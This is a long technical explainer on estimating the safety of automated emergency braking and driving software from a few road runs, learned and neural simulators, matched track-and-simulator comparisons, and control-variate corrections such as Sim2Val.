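The main difficulty with fitting a model to a few drives arises even when the model is simple and the measurements are perfect. In an invented example, an engineer tests AEB in ten braking runs, none of which ends in a collision. For each run, the engineer measures the safety margin, which is how much later AEB could have started braking and still avoided the collision. The average margin is 1.0 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.25 seconds.

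The engineer assumes that the margins follow a normal distribution and builds a simulator that draws from it. A collision occurs when the margin is below zero, which is four standard deviations below the average. Under this distribution, the probability of a collision is about 3 in 100,000. Ten million simulated runs would produce about 317 collisions, so the random error of the simulated rate would be only 6 per cent.

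That precision is misleading because the standard deviation comes from ten runs. Its 95 per cent confidence interval goes from 0.17 to 0.46 seconds.

| Standard deviation | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.17 s | 3 in a billion |
| 0.25 s | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.46 s | 1.4 in 100 |

All three probabilities are compatible with the same ten runs, yet the highest is nearly five million times the lowest. Running more simulations cannot narrow this range. The table also leaves out the uncertainty in the average, which has an interval from 0.82 to 1.18 seconds.

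Even this range assumes a normal distribution, and ten runs are too few to check that assumption near zero, where collisions occur. The smallest of ten such margins would typically be about 0.6 seconds, so the simulator has to extrapolate from there to zero. Suppose the camera completely misses the obstacle once in 200 approaches. Ten runs would include no such miss 95 per cent of the time, and their margins would then look normally distributed. But the true probability of a collision would be at least 1 in 200, about 160 times the simulator's figure.

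Without any assumption about the distribution, ten runs with no collision show only that AEB fails less than 26 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 3 in 100,000 would take about 100,000 runs. Extreme value theory is a better-founded way to extend the curve, but it needs many more near misses than ten runs can provide.

### What a few drives can support

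Ten runs still show how the system typically behaves. The engineer can estimate the average margin to within about 0.2 seconds, which may be enough to tune a warning or notice that the brakes respond late.

Ten runs of each can also be enough to compare two designs. If a second version of AEB has an average margin of 1.4 seconds in ten runs, with the same standard deviation, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Distinguishing a 90 per cent success rate from a 95 per cent one took about 430 runs of each version. Comparing margins takes far fewer because every run contributes information, not just those that end in a collision.

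A version with a larger average margin can still have more collisions. If the second version's standard deviation were 0.5 seconds instead of 0.25, the normal model would predict about 80 times as many collisions for it as for the first.

A learned simulator is also a sensible way to choose the next test. An engineer can use it to search thousands of combinations of speed, distance and road surface for those with the smallest predicted margin, then try these on the track. An error in the simulator would then waste a run rather than lead the engineer to approve an unsafe car.

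None of this gives the rate of events that are missing from the recordings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily a fitted model can lose such events. The researchers tested automated driving software in a simulator and fitted a small network to predict how close the car would come to other road users. In some runs the car halted in the middle of the road for no reason, much like a false activation of AEB. This happened once in 3,000 runs of a scenario where the car follows a pedestrian, and 26 times in 3,000 runs of another scenario. The researchers reported the fault, removed these runs and refitted the network. Its largest error in the pedestrian-following scenario fell from 13.4 m to 0.7 m.

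Removing the halts was reasonable for a study of collisions with the road user ahead. But anyone who later used the network to estimate how often the car stops without cause would get zero. If the engineers had recorded only ten runs, there would have been a 92 per cent chance of not seeing even one of the more common halts.

Li and colleagues also give a formula for how far such a network can be trusted. With K random runs and a confidence level of 1 − η, the network's error may exceed the stated limit in at most this share of situations:

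2 / K × (ln(1 / η) + 1)

Reducing this share to 1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 1,600 runs. With ten runs and 95 per cent confidence, the share is 80 per cent, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. Even 1 per cent is large when the failures that matter happen once in 100,000 encounters.

### Priors, uncertainty estimates and better drives

One defense of small learned simulators is that engineers rarely start from nothing. If records from similar cars were as informative as another 90 braking runs, the range for the collision probability would run from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, a factor of about 100 instead of nearly five million. This large gain depends on the cars being similar in rare cases as well as typical ones. A new camera could have the same average margin as the old one but fail on different obstacles.

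Another approach is to account for uncertainty in the fit instead of relying on a single best fit. In the ten-run example, the engineer can average over all the means and standard deviations that might have produced the data. With a standard uninformative prior, the probability of a collision on the next run rises to about 2 in 1,000, some 65 times the best-fit figure. This estimate reflects the limited data much better, and it would stop most people from approving the system on ten runs. However, it still depends on the normal distribution and leaves out the camera that misses an obstacle once in 200 approaches.

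Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues calculated a band of three standard deviations around their predictions, which should contain 99.7 per cent of the true values if the errors are normally distributed. Over one-second simulations, it contained 91.6 per cent of the sideways positions and only 68.5 per cent of the car's directions. They suggest that errors lasting several time steps may be part of the reason. Engineers can detect such overconfidence by testing the model on recordings they didn't use to fit it, but a few recordings can test only the middle of the distribution. Checking whether a predicted 1-in-100,000 event is that rare requires either a very large number of runs or some other way of using real runs to correct the simulator.

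The most practical answer is to choose more informative drives. A single recording in slow traffic could separate the two drivers who both want a gap of 42 m at 25 metres per second, while ten more recordings of steady motorway driving would not. Kong and colleagues apply this idea to their simulated training data, choosing drivers about whom the network is uncertain and pairing them with varied but realistic traffic. In the version with correlated differences, this improved their score for the predicted spread of outcomes by 27 to 41 per cent compared with two simpler ways of choosing. Their method saved simulations, but Huang, Lam and Zhao use similar reasoning to choose track runs for real cars.

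Engineers who choose drives this way need a second set not chosen for difficulty, because difficult drives don't represent ordinary traffic.

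## Neural simulators trained on large driving records

A few recorded drives contain hardly any unusual situations, and they can't show how a camera image would change if the car took a different path. Companies and researchers with much larger driving records train neural networks to fill these gaps. Scene reconstruction turns one recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene that a simulated car can drive through in a different way. Traffic models learn from hundreds of thousands of short recordings how road users react to one another. World models are trained on large video collections and generate what the car's sensors would register next, given a starting image and the car's steering and braking.

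### Re-driving a recorded scene

A common reconstruction method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a very large number of small, translucent, coloured blobs. The software renders the blobs from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts the blobs until the two match. Each moving vehicle has its own blobs, so engineers can shift or remove the vehicle. One pass along a street can provide enough data, because the method doesn't have to learn anything about streets in general.

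In closed-loop use, the simulator renders the view from the tested car's current position, the driving software reacts to it, and the car moves. This works best close to the recorded path. Waymo (2026) reports in *The Waymo World Model* that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original. Waymo was promoting a competing method, but the limitation follows from how reconstruction works. A camera that passes a parked van records only one side of it, so the simulator has no data for rendering the other side.

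This affects AEB less than functions that steer. A car that brakes harder than it did in the recording reaches each point later, but its camera still points along the same line, whereas a car that swerves three metres into the next lane needs views that nobody recorded. The larger problem for AEB is that the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths, as in resimulation.

Researchers compare driving programs in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, which uses reconstructed scenes. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a small camera-only program did better in AlpaSim than two versions of NVIDIA's own driving model, Alpamayo. The small program had trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, while the first version of Alpamayo had trained on 80,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings. About 7 of the 1,800 hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped the program adapt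 to reconstructed images, although it also did well on other benchmarks. Without road runs, the comparison can't show whether the programs would rank the same way in traffic.

KE:SAI also describes a fault that closed-loop simulation can expose. Programs trained to imitate drivers tend to continue at their current speed, because that predicts most of what a driver does next, and they then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. A replay can hide this because the human driver in the recording has already started braking, and the program only has to continue the falling speed it receives. In a closed loop, the car slows down only if the program brakes.

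### Learned road users

Engineers use traffic models to make the surrounding traffic react. Many current models, including the widely used SMART, work like language models. They divide recorded driving into short movements, and a network learns to predict each road user's next movement from the map and everyone's recent positions. In simulation, the software under test controls one car, and the model picks a movement for every other road user. The scene advances by a fraction of a second, and the model picks again from the new positions. Researchers often train such models on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose training set has about 500,000 nine-second scenes, or 52 days of driving.

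Small errors build up in these simulators, as they do in a fitted vehicle model, because one odd movement puts a road user in a position that the recordings don't contain. Developers therefore add a second stage of training inside the simulation. In the CAT-K method, the model proposes several next movements and trains on the one closest to the recording.

Even after this stage, learned road users collide often. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured collision rates of 5.5 per cent for SMART and 4.7 per cent for a CAT-K model in eight-second simulations. A human-driven car travelling at 25 mph covers about 90 metres in eight seconds and, at the US rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, would crash in one in 5.5 million such stretches. Some of the simulated collisions may be harmless overlaps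 between the simple shapes that represent vehicles, but either way the simulated rates are useless for estimating a real crash rate.

Off-road rates also require careful interpretation. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), about 17 per cent of the recorded road users count as off the road, perhaps because some are in car parks or driveways. After eight seconds, the simulated road users reach 1.3 to 1.9 times that rate. The paper attributes the excess to accumulating errors.

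Wang, Xiang and colleagues trace some of the bad driving to the recordings. A driver may brake for an obstacle that a lorry hides from the recording car's sensors. The recording contains the braking but not its cause, so the model learns to simulate drivers who sometimes stop for no reason. The researchers trained a second network to judge proposed movements against the whole simulated scene, using rules about safety, traffic law and physically possible motion. This reduced collisions by 31 per cent and traffic violations by 33 per cent, which is useful but small compared with the gap between the model and human drivers.

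Rule-based road users tend to have the opposite fault of avoiding accidents too well. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) describes a test of one simple driving program in two simulators, with 5 million runs of 400 metres in each, or about 1.2 million miles. In SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules, the program never crashed. In traffic modelled on recorded driving, it crashed 276 times, or once per 4,500 miles. That is nearly 70 times the US rate for crashed vehicles, so the program may have been poor, the simulated traffic too dangerous, or both. The crash-free result in SUMO is no more informative, because SUMO's traffic avoids accidents by design. Even an event-free test of 4.9 million miles there would provide no evidence about the car.

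Both faults would distort a test of AEB. A false activation looks harmless if the simulated drivers behind the car react too well, and correct emergency braking seems to cause rear-end collisions if they react too badly.

### Matching real crash rates

The most direct attempt to get the crash rate right is NeuralNDE, which Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, built for a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors had recorded every vehicle there, which avoids much of the problem of hidden causes. The simulator repeats these steps every 0.4 seconds:

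1. A network trained on the recordings predicts the next movements of all vehicles.
2. A "conflict critic" checks whether these movements could lead to a collision.
3. If they could, the simulator lets the dangerous movement go ahead with a certain probability. Otherwise, another network, trained on physics and driving rules, changes the movements to resolve the conflict.

The first network alone would crash far too often, because its training data consist almost entirely of normal driving. With all three steps, the simulator produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km over about 15,000 simulated hours, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues chose the probability in the third step to fit real crash statistics, so the agreement shows mainly that the adjustment worked.

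The researchers give crash rate and crash type as examples of what they fitted, so near misses are better evidence, provided they were not fitted too. The researchers compared the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Both simulated distributions were close to the real ones, as was crash severity.

All of this crash evidence comes from one place, where the crash rate per mile is about 100 times the US average. Yan and colleagues also simulated a German roundabout, but only compared normal driving there. In another test, on a small road network, the "real" traffic was generated by the SUMO simulator. They add that people may drive differently around an automated car. The same problem could arise with new AEB. A simulator tuned to match how often human drivers hit each other may not correctly predict how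 often they hit a car that brakes early.

Researchers can also start with rule-based drivers and add mistakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulator in which the probability of each human error is set so that the rate, types and locations of crashes match several years of Michigan crash records. The later *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to how often drivers make it. If drivers look away twice as often, they have twice as many crashes from looking away. The assumption fails for crashes that need two independent errors. If drivers look away twice as often and also follow too closely twice as often, crashes that require both errors become four times as frequent.

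### Waymo's realism score

Few traffic models can be checked against real crash data, so researchers usually compare them on Waymo's public benchmark, *Sim Agents*. Each model receives one second of recorded movement and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark then measures how probable the real continuation was, given those 32 versions, in terms of speed, acceleration, distances to other road users, collisions, road edges and red lights.

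Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the calculation. For each feature, such as speed, the benchmark sorts the simulated values into 20 bins and finds the share p that falls into the same bin as the recording. If 16 of the 32 versions have about the recorded speed at some moment, p is 0.5. The feature's score combines all n road users and moments:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

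The overall score is a weighted sum of the feature scores, and higher is better. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* lists a score of 0.3985 for a crude model in which everyone keeps a constant speed. The two best models it lists, TrajTok and SMART-R1, score 0.7852 and 0.7855. The real recordings score 0.8330, but that figure comes from a 2024 paper, and Waymo has since changed the metric. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

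These scores are strong evidence that the models reproduce ordinary driving, but they contain little information about crashes. Hardly anyone crashes in the recordings, so a model whose road users crash once in 1,000 scenes would score about 0.999 on the collision feature, and one whose road users crash once in 5 million scenes would score almost 1. This 5,000-fold difference in crash rate would barely change the total score.

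A higher realism score doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, compared two driving programs in 10,000 test scenes. The program that scored 0.755 for realism caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes, while the one that scored about 0.725 caused them in 0.7 per cent.

Ahmadi and colleagues trained a traffic model directly on the realism score. Their method removes each simulated version in turn, recalculates the score and rewards the versions whose removal lowers it most. They report that this made the model more realistic than earlier ones. However, the score is no longer an independent check on this model, because the model may have learned to raise it in ways that don't make other features of traffic more realistic.

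### Generated sensor data

A traffic model supplies positions, but a test of the whole car also needs camera images and other sensor data. World models generate this sensor data directly. *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how Baidu's Apollo World does this. The model takes the current scene and the car's steering, accelerator and brake signals, predicts how the traffic will change, and generates the next camera image and lidar scan. The driving software uses these to compute new control signals, and the cycle repeats frame by frame.

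The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data matching its own sensors. According to the company, engineers can change the weather with a text instruction, rearrange the road, try a different route through a recorded drive, or convert a dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. This account comes only from Waymo, and its announcement includes no error measurements.

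A world model can fill in the far side of the parked van, which reconstruction cannot, but the result is only a plausible guess. The model may also add objects that don't belong or make existing ones disappear. Suppose it puts a non-existent pedestrian in the car's path once every 10,000 miles. An AEB system that never brakes falsely on the road would then appear in simulation to brake falsely about 160 times as often as the US rear-end benchmark allows. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and never comes out, the encounter that would have tested AEB doesn't happen. Waymo acknowledges that stable quality becomes harder to maintain as a simulation gets longer. Baidu's criteria for a good world model include persistence and accurate physics, such as longer braking distances in rain.

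Missing sensor data is another limitation. Waymo lists camera and lidar data as outputs of its world model but doesn't mention radar, which it relies on in heavy rain and fog. A simulator without radar echoes can't reproduce the false alarms that overhead metal causes in AEB.

World models are most useful for finding failures. When an engineer requests a scene in words, its probability in real traffic is unknown, so the engineer can't weight a crash in that scene for a crash-rate estimate. Generating a hazard also doesn't ensure that the car will handle it. The San Antonio incident happened two months after Waymo presented a generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac.

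Developers hope to use simulators to reduce road testing. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), the head of Baidu's world model team says that each new software version is road-tested for more than 700,000 km on average, with a safety operator on board and no dangerous situations allowed. By the event-free formula, passing this test shows with 95 per cent confidence that such situations happen less than once per 233,000 km. Industry observers quoted by 机器之心 say Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 km a day, so at that rate it could cover the same distance in a week. The virtual distance would be equivalent only if dangerous situations were as frequent and as difficult in Apollo World as on the road.

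### New cities, cars and sensors

A company with a large simulator would like to adapt it to a new city using a few local drives. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation how well driving programs transfer from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. The same kind of program can also control the road users in a traffic model.

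A program trained on Boston recordings reached its destination in 42 per cent of Singapore test scenes. One trained only on 3,200 nine-second Singapore scenes, or eight hours of driving, reached it in 55 per cent. The researchers then trained the Boston program further by having copies of it drive among each other on Singapore's map. They rewarded it for arriving and penalised it for collisions, leaving the road and straying too far from how the original Boston program drove. Without any Singapore recordings, it succeeded in 87 to 94 per cent of scenes, depending on when training stopped. A program trained with both the eight hours of recordings and this simulated driving did only modestly better.

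The map helped so much because most of the serious errors involved the road. The share of scenes in which the program drove off the road fell from 36 to 0.9 per cent. But a map contains little information about how closely people follow or how readily they let others in, and the researchers name local driving culture as a remaining difficulty. This matters more for simulating traffic than for getting a car to its destination.

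Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount of human driving data. They compared a SMART traffic model that imitates drivers with a program that practised against copies of itself for the equivalent of about 60 years. During this practice, a penalty kept the program's driving close to a small sample of human driving. In the test, other road users followed their recorded paths. The table gives the share of scenes in which the tested program caused a collision.

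| Human driving data | Imitation | Self-practice with human sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Half an hour of human driving data was enough for most of the improvement, and the realism score did not rise further with more data. But the half hour came from about 200 separate nine-second clips, which vary far more than a single half-hour drive. The self-practice also used maps, starting positions and destinations from the Waymo dataset, and the test scenes came from the same dataset. In the 200 hardest scenes, the collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would apply to real roads.

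Pretraining helps when engineers want to add a new control to an existing traffic model. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) left a trained model unchanged and added small networks that let engineers direct individual road users with a sketched path, a behaviour code or a sentence. Training on as few as 500 scenes, about 75 minutes of driving, gave competitive control. The realism score also rose by 0.02 to 0.03, but the researchers derived the sketches and codes from the real continuations of the scenes, which gave the model hints about what happened next.

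None of these experiments changed the car or its sensors, and they all used lists of objects and positions, which leave out how a different camera or radar responds. A few drives may be enough to fit a simulator to a new car's brakes and steering, but they won't contain the rare objects on which a new sensor fails. Waymo's dashcam conversion turns recordings from one sensor into data for another, so it would solve part of this problem if it is accurate.

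### When driver and simulator share their records

Waymo states that most simulation models in the industry train only on the road data their developers collect. Developers usually train the driving software on the same data. If the fleet has never encountered a certain kind of obstacle, the software may fail to recognise it, and the simulator is unlikely to generate it.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual obstacle and a fleet's records lack 50 of them. The driving software fails on 20 of those 50 and on 10 of the other 950. A simulator built from another source, and missing 50 kinds at random, would contain about 28 of the 30 kinds on which the software fails. A simulator trained on the fleet's own records would contain only 10 of them, even though it covers just as many kinds of obstacle. Once the developer had corrected those 10 faults, the software would pass every test in the simulator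 but still fail on the 20 kinds missing from the records.

Baidu's system has this structure. 机器之心 reports that Apollo World both trains and tests Baidu's driving system. Its scenes come from fleet recordings, and Baidu uses the faults it finds to train the driving system further. This process is good at correcting faults that appear in the recordings or in variations on them. Baidu's fleet operates in 28 cities and has driven more than 350 million km, so the gaps in its recordings may be small, but the simulator and the driving system are likely to share those that remain.

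Waymo addresses the risk in two ways. Genie 3's training on general video gives the simulator images of things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo also uses a separate AI system, the Critic, to find bad driving on the road and in simulation, because otherwise the driving software might be evaluating itself. Both measures should help, but the lidar part of the simulator still depends on Waymo's sensors, and the Critic can only judge situations that occur on the road or in the simulator.

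Evidence from outside the fleet is a stronger safeguard. Police crash reports include crashes that the company's cars never encountered, and roadside sensors record vehicles that a car's own sensors would miss. Matched road and simulator runs are also necessary. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to make an estimate from road runs more precise, not to replace those runs. A company can also train a version of its simulator without one city's recordings, then check whether that city's unusual incidents ever appear in the simulation.

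## Matched road and simulator runs

In a matched comparison, engineers put the same software through the same situation in a real car and in a simulator, then compare the results. Repeating this over many situations measures the simulation gap. With enough pairs, engineers can also use cheap simulated runs to make an estimate from road runs more precise, even if the simulator is partly wrong.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 132 compared the two directly or in matched runs, but only 34 of the 235 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or time to collision. Measures of sensor data and of the car's path were far more common. The review distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. When a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, the simulation has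 given its makers false confidence. A failure that occurs only in simulation is a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time but doesn't endanger anyone.

### Making the runs match

Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, describe how they did this at Volvo Cars:

1. They designed a scenario, such as a slower car cutting in ahead.
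2. On a test track, a soft dummy car on a motorised platform followed the planned path while the automated car drove itself. They repeated each scenario five times.
3. They aligned the recordings by the distance between the two cars, because each run had started slightly differently.
4. They adjusted the simulated scenario to the speeds and paths actually driven, then ran the same software in it.

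The adjustment covers only the approach and the dummy's path, so the simulated car can still react differently from the real one. But the simulator used ideal sensors, which report every object in view, so the comparison doesn't test whether the car's camera would have recognised the dummy.

Even a careful track test never repeats exactly. In *Simulations on Consumer Tests*, Berger, Block and colleagues (2015) ran more than 2,700 simulations of an emergency braking system in European and US consumer tests. They varied the car's path within the tolerances of the test rules, which are 10 cm to either side in the European test, and the system braked at different moments from run to run. Two valid track runs of the same test can therefore differ, so engineers need several to tell this scatter from the simulation gap.

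### Emergency braking on the track and in simulation

In *Virtual Simulation Based Assessment of ADAS in Consumer Tests by openPASS*, Fahrenkrog, Hammouda and colleagues compared a simulated AEB system with a real one in 22 scenarios from the European consumer tests, with one simulated run and two track runs per scenario.

| Vehicle ahead | Scenarios | Collisions in simulation | Collisions on the track |
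|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 |
| Braking | 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 8 |

The simulator underestimated how well the AEB performed in scenarios with braking vehicles. In one of these scenarios, the simulated AEB started braking one second before the predicted impact, while the real system started about 1.8 and 2.0 seconds before it. Fahrenkrog and colleagues, most of whom work at BMW, had used a simplified model of the AEB software and had not tuned it for the comparison, so part of the gap may come from the AEB model rather than the simulated traffic or brakes. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation reduces this problem by connecting real vehicle hardware to simulated surroundings. Salaani and Elsasser used this approach for heavy vehicles and checked it against experiments in *Heavy Vehicle Hardware-in-the-Loop Crash Avoidance Safety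 System Simulation with Experimental Validation*.

The perfect agreement in the other 18 scenarios is limited evidence of the simulator's accuracy, because a program that always predicted "no collision", without simulating anything, would have agreed just as well. Some of the margins were also small. With a stationary vehicle ahead, the car stopped about half a metre short of it. At 50 km/h, braking 0.04 seconds later would have used up that distance. A timing error too small to matter in ordinary driving can therefore turn a pass into a collision, so agreement in easy cases doesn't establish agreement near a crash.

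*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) deliberately included cases near that boundary. In its scenario, an automated car turned right while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated halfway. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario and counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2 per cent were unsafe. They then chose seven versions, some unsafe, some marginal and some clearly safe, and ran them 23 times on a track in California.

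| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The simulator correctly predicted whether the run would be safe in 19 of 23 track runs, or 83 per cent. Calling every run safe would have been right in 74 per cent. The simulator was much more useful for finding danger, as nearly two-thirds of the runs it predicted to be unsafe were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. By comparison, only 2 per cent of the simulated encounters had been unsafe.

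In the single case of false confidence, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one of three track runs. Track runs of the same version also differed a lot. In one version, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand. Results also varied when Fremont and colleagues simulated the same run five times, but much less.

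Matched tests with small-scale cars also give mixed results. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared such a car with its digital twin and found important differences, even though the model was faithful. For some kinds of test, however, the outcomes carried over well enough to skip the physical run. Engineers can find where such differences arise by replacing one part at a time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes hundreds of matched tests, including tests in mixed reality, where physical components work inside a simulation. The aim was to separate errors in the car's motion from errors in what it perceives.

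### Two simulators, two verdicts

Simulators can also give different results for the same test. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians. Each scene had one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing it. A search program looked for dangerous encounters and produced 400 from each simulator, which the researchers then repeated in the other. They called an encounter unsafe if the system failed to detect the pedestrian and the car and pedestrian collided or came very close.

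Only 34 per cent of the 229 unsafe encounters from PreScan were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while 90 per cent of the 236 from Pro-SiVIC were also unsafe in PreScan. Most of the PreScan cases that became safe in Pro-SiVIC did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, which had nothing to do with the warning system. In the other 45, the warning system detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC but not in PreScan.

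In 38 other encounters, the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC, so PreScan is not consistently the more cautious simulator. Without track runs, nobody can tell which simulator was closer to reality. The agreement rates are lower than they would be in ordinary traffic because the search program picks out encounters where small differences change the result. The only consistent pattern of failure that Borg and colleagues found was that the system missed pedestrians when the car drove at 72 km/h or more. That pattern is more trustworthy than any individual failure.

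*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a program that searches for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails in two simulators. A failure counted as valid if it occurred in all three of the simulators used in the study. On average, 70 per cent of the failures found this way were valid, compared with 47 per cent for a search in one simulator. More than half of the failures found in a single simulator may therefore result from faults in that simulator.

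An ensemble can filter out such false alarms, but it protects less well against false confidence. If every simulator leaves out glare from a wet road, they will all show the car as safe in that glare. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted failures in a digital twin better than either did alone, but a digital twin is also a simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that such results don't establish that when simulators match each other, they also match the road.

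### Correcting a road estimate with simulated runs

Engineers can use a simulator to correct for luck in a small road sample. Suppose a car's average distance to the nearest vehicle is 10 metres in 100 road runs and 12 metres in simulations of the same 100 situations. The engineers then simulate 1,000 more situations drawn from the same traffic, and the average falls to 11 metres. The 100 road situations were evidently a little roomier than usual, so the engineers should lower their estimate of 10 metres.

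The method of control variates calculates by how much:

corrected average = road average + β × (average of extra simulated runs − average of paired simulated runs)

With β = 0.9, the corrected average is 10 + 0.9 × (11 − 12), or 9.1 metres.

The best β depends on how well simulated and real results move together. Let n be the number of pairs, k the number of extra simulated runs and r the correlation between the real and simulated results in a pair. Let σ be the standard deviation of the road results and τ that of the simulated ones. If all situations are independent draws from the same traffic, the variance of the corrected average is

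(σ² − 2 × β × r × σ × τ + β² × τ²) / n + β² × τ² / k

The term divided by n comes from the pairs, and the term divided by k from the extra simulations. The variance is smallest when

β = k / (n + k) × r × σ / τ

Substituting this β gives

σ² / n × [1 − r² × k / (n + k)]

The road runs alone would have a variance of σ² / n, so the square brackets contain the factor by which simulation reduces it. The same expression can be rearranged as

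σ² × [(1 − r²) / n + r² / (n + k)]

In this form, the share of the variation that the simulator can predict, r², averages out over all n + k situations. The rest averages out only over the n road runs, however many simulations the engineers add.

Even with a perfect simulator, where r is 1, the variance is σ² / (n + k). Each extra simulation then adds as much precision as one road run, so the effective road sample grows by a factor of at most (n + k) / n. A company with 100 pairs and 1,000 extra simulations can get at most the precision of 1,100 road runs.

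The formula also tells engineers how to divide a budget, which Luo and colleagues work out in an appendix to their paper on Sim2Val, NVIDIA's version of the method. The best number of simulations per road run, counting the paired one, is

r / √(1 − r²) × √(cost of a road run / cost of a simulated run)

If a road run costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, this gives about 21 simulations per road run at a correlation of 0.9 and about six at 0.5. A company whose simulator results correlate weakly with its road results should therefore spend more of its budget on driving.

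Researchers also use control variates entirely within simulation. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines several simple stand-ins for the tested car to make importance sampling more precise. This reduces the random error in the simulated crash rate but not the gap between that rate and the real one.

### What 138 pairs were worth

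Luo and colleagues also ran the main test of the method on real cars. They selected intersections and curves from road tests of an automated car and rebuilt each event in a neural simulator. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording, then let the same driving software used on the road control the car for eight seconds. They compared the road and simulator runs on distance to the nearest vehicle and distance from the centre of the lane.

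| Events and measure | Pairs | Extra simulations | Reduction in variance | Equivalent road events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% | 807 |
| Intersections, lane position | 138 | 781 | 81.7% | about 750 |
| Curves, nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% | about 250 |
| Curves, lane position | 75 | 423 | 74.3% | about 290 |

The 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections as precisely as 807 road events would have. The estimate fell from 10.6 to 9.6, presumably in metres, and its standard error fell from 1.02 to 0.42. The figure of 807 is calculated, and nobody drove that many events to check whether their average was closer to 9.6 than to 10.6.

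Luo and colleagues give a correlation of 0.995 for this measure. With that value, the formula gives a variance reduction of 84.1 per cent, equivalent to about 870 road events. Their own figure differs because they calculated the variance from the data, using the actual spread of the simulated distances in the extra runs, while the formula assumes the same spread as in the pairs. A variance about a tenth higher in the extra runs would explain the whole difference. Both figures are close to the limit of 919, the total number of situations, so a more accurate simulator would have added little, and more simulations would have helped more.

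A correlation of 0.995 is very high, but probably little of it is due to the driving software. Each simulation starts from the recorded positions of the surrounding vehicles. At a crowded intersection, some vehicle will usually still be nearby eight seconds later, whatever the software does, and on an empty road there will be none. This makes the average distance easy to predict, so the correlation is weak evidence that the simulator would also predict whether the car brakes in time.

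At lower correlations, the gain shrinks quickly. The table applies the formula to the same 138 pairs.

| Correlation | Equivalent road events with 781 extra simulations | With unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 919 | Unlimited |
| 0.995 | 870 | 13,800 |
| 0.9 | 443 | 726 |
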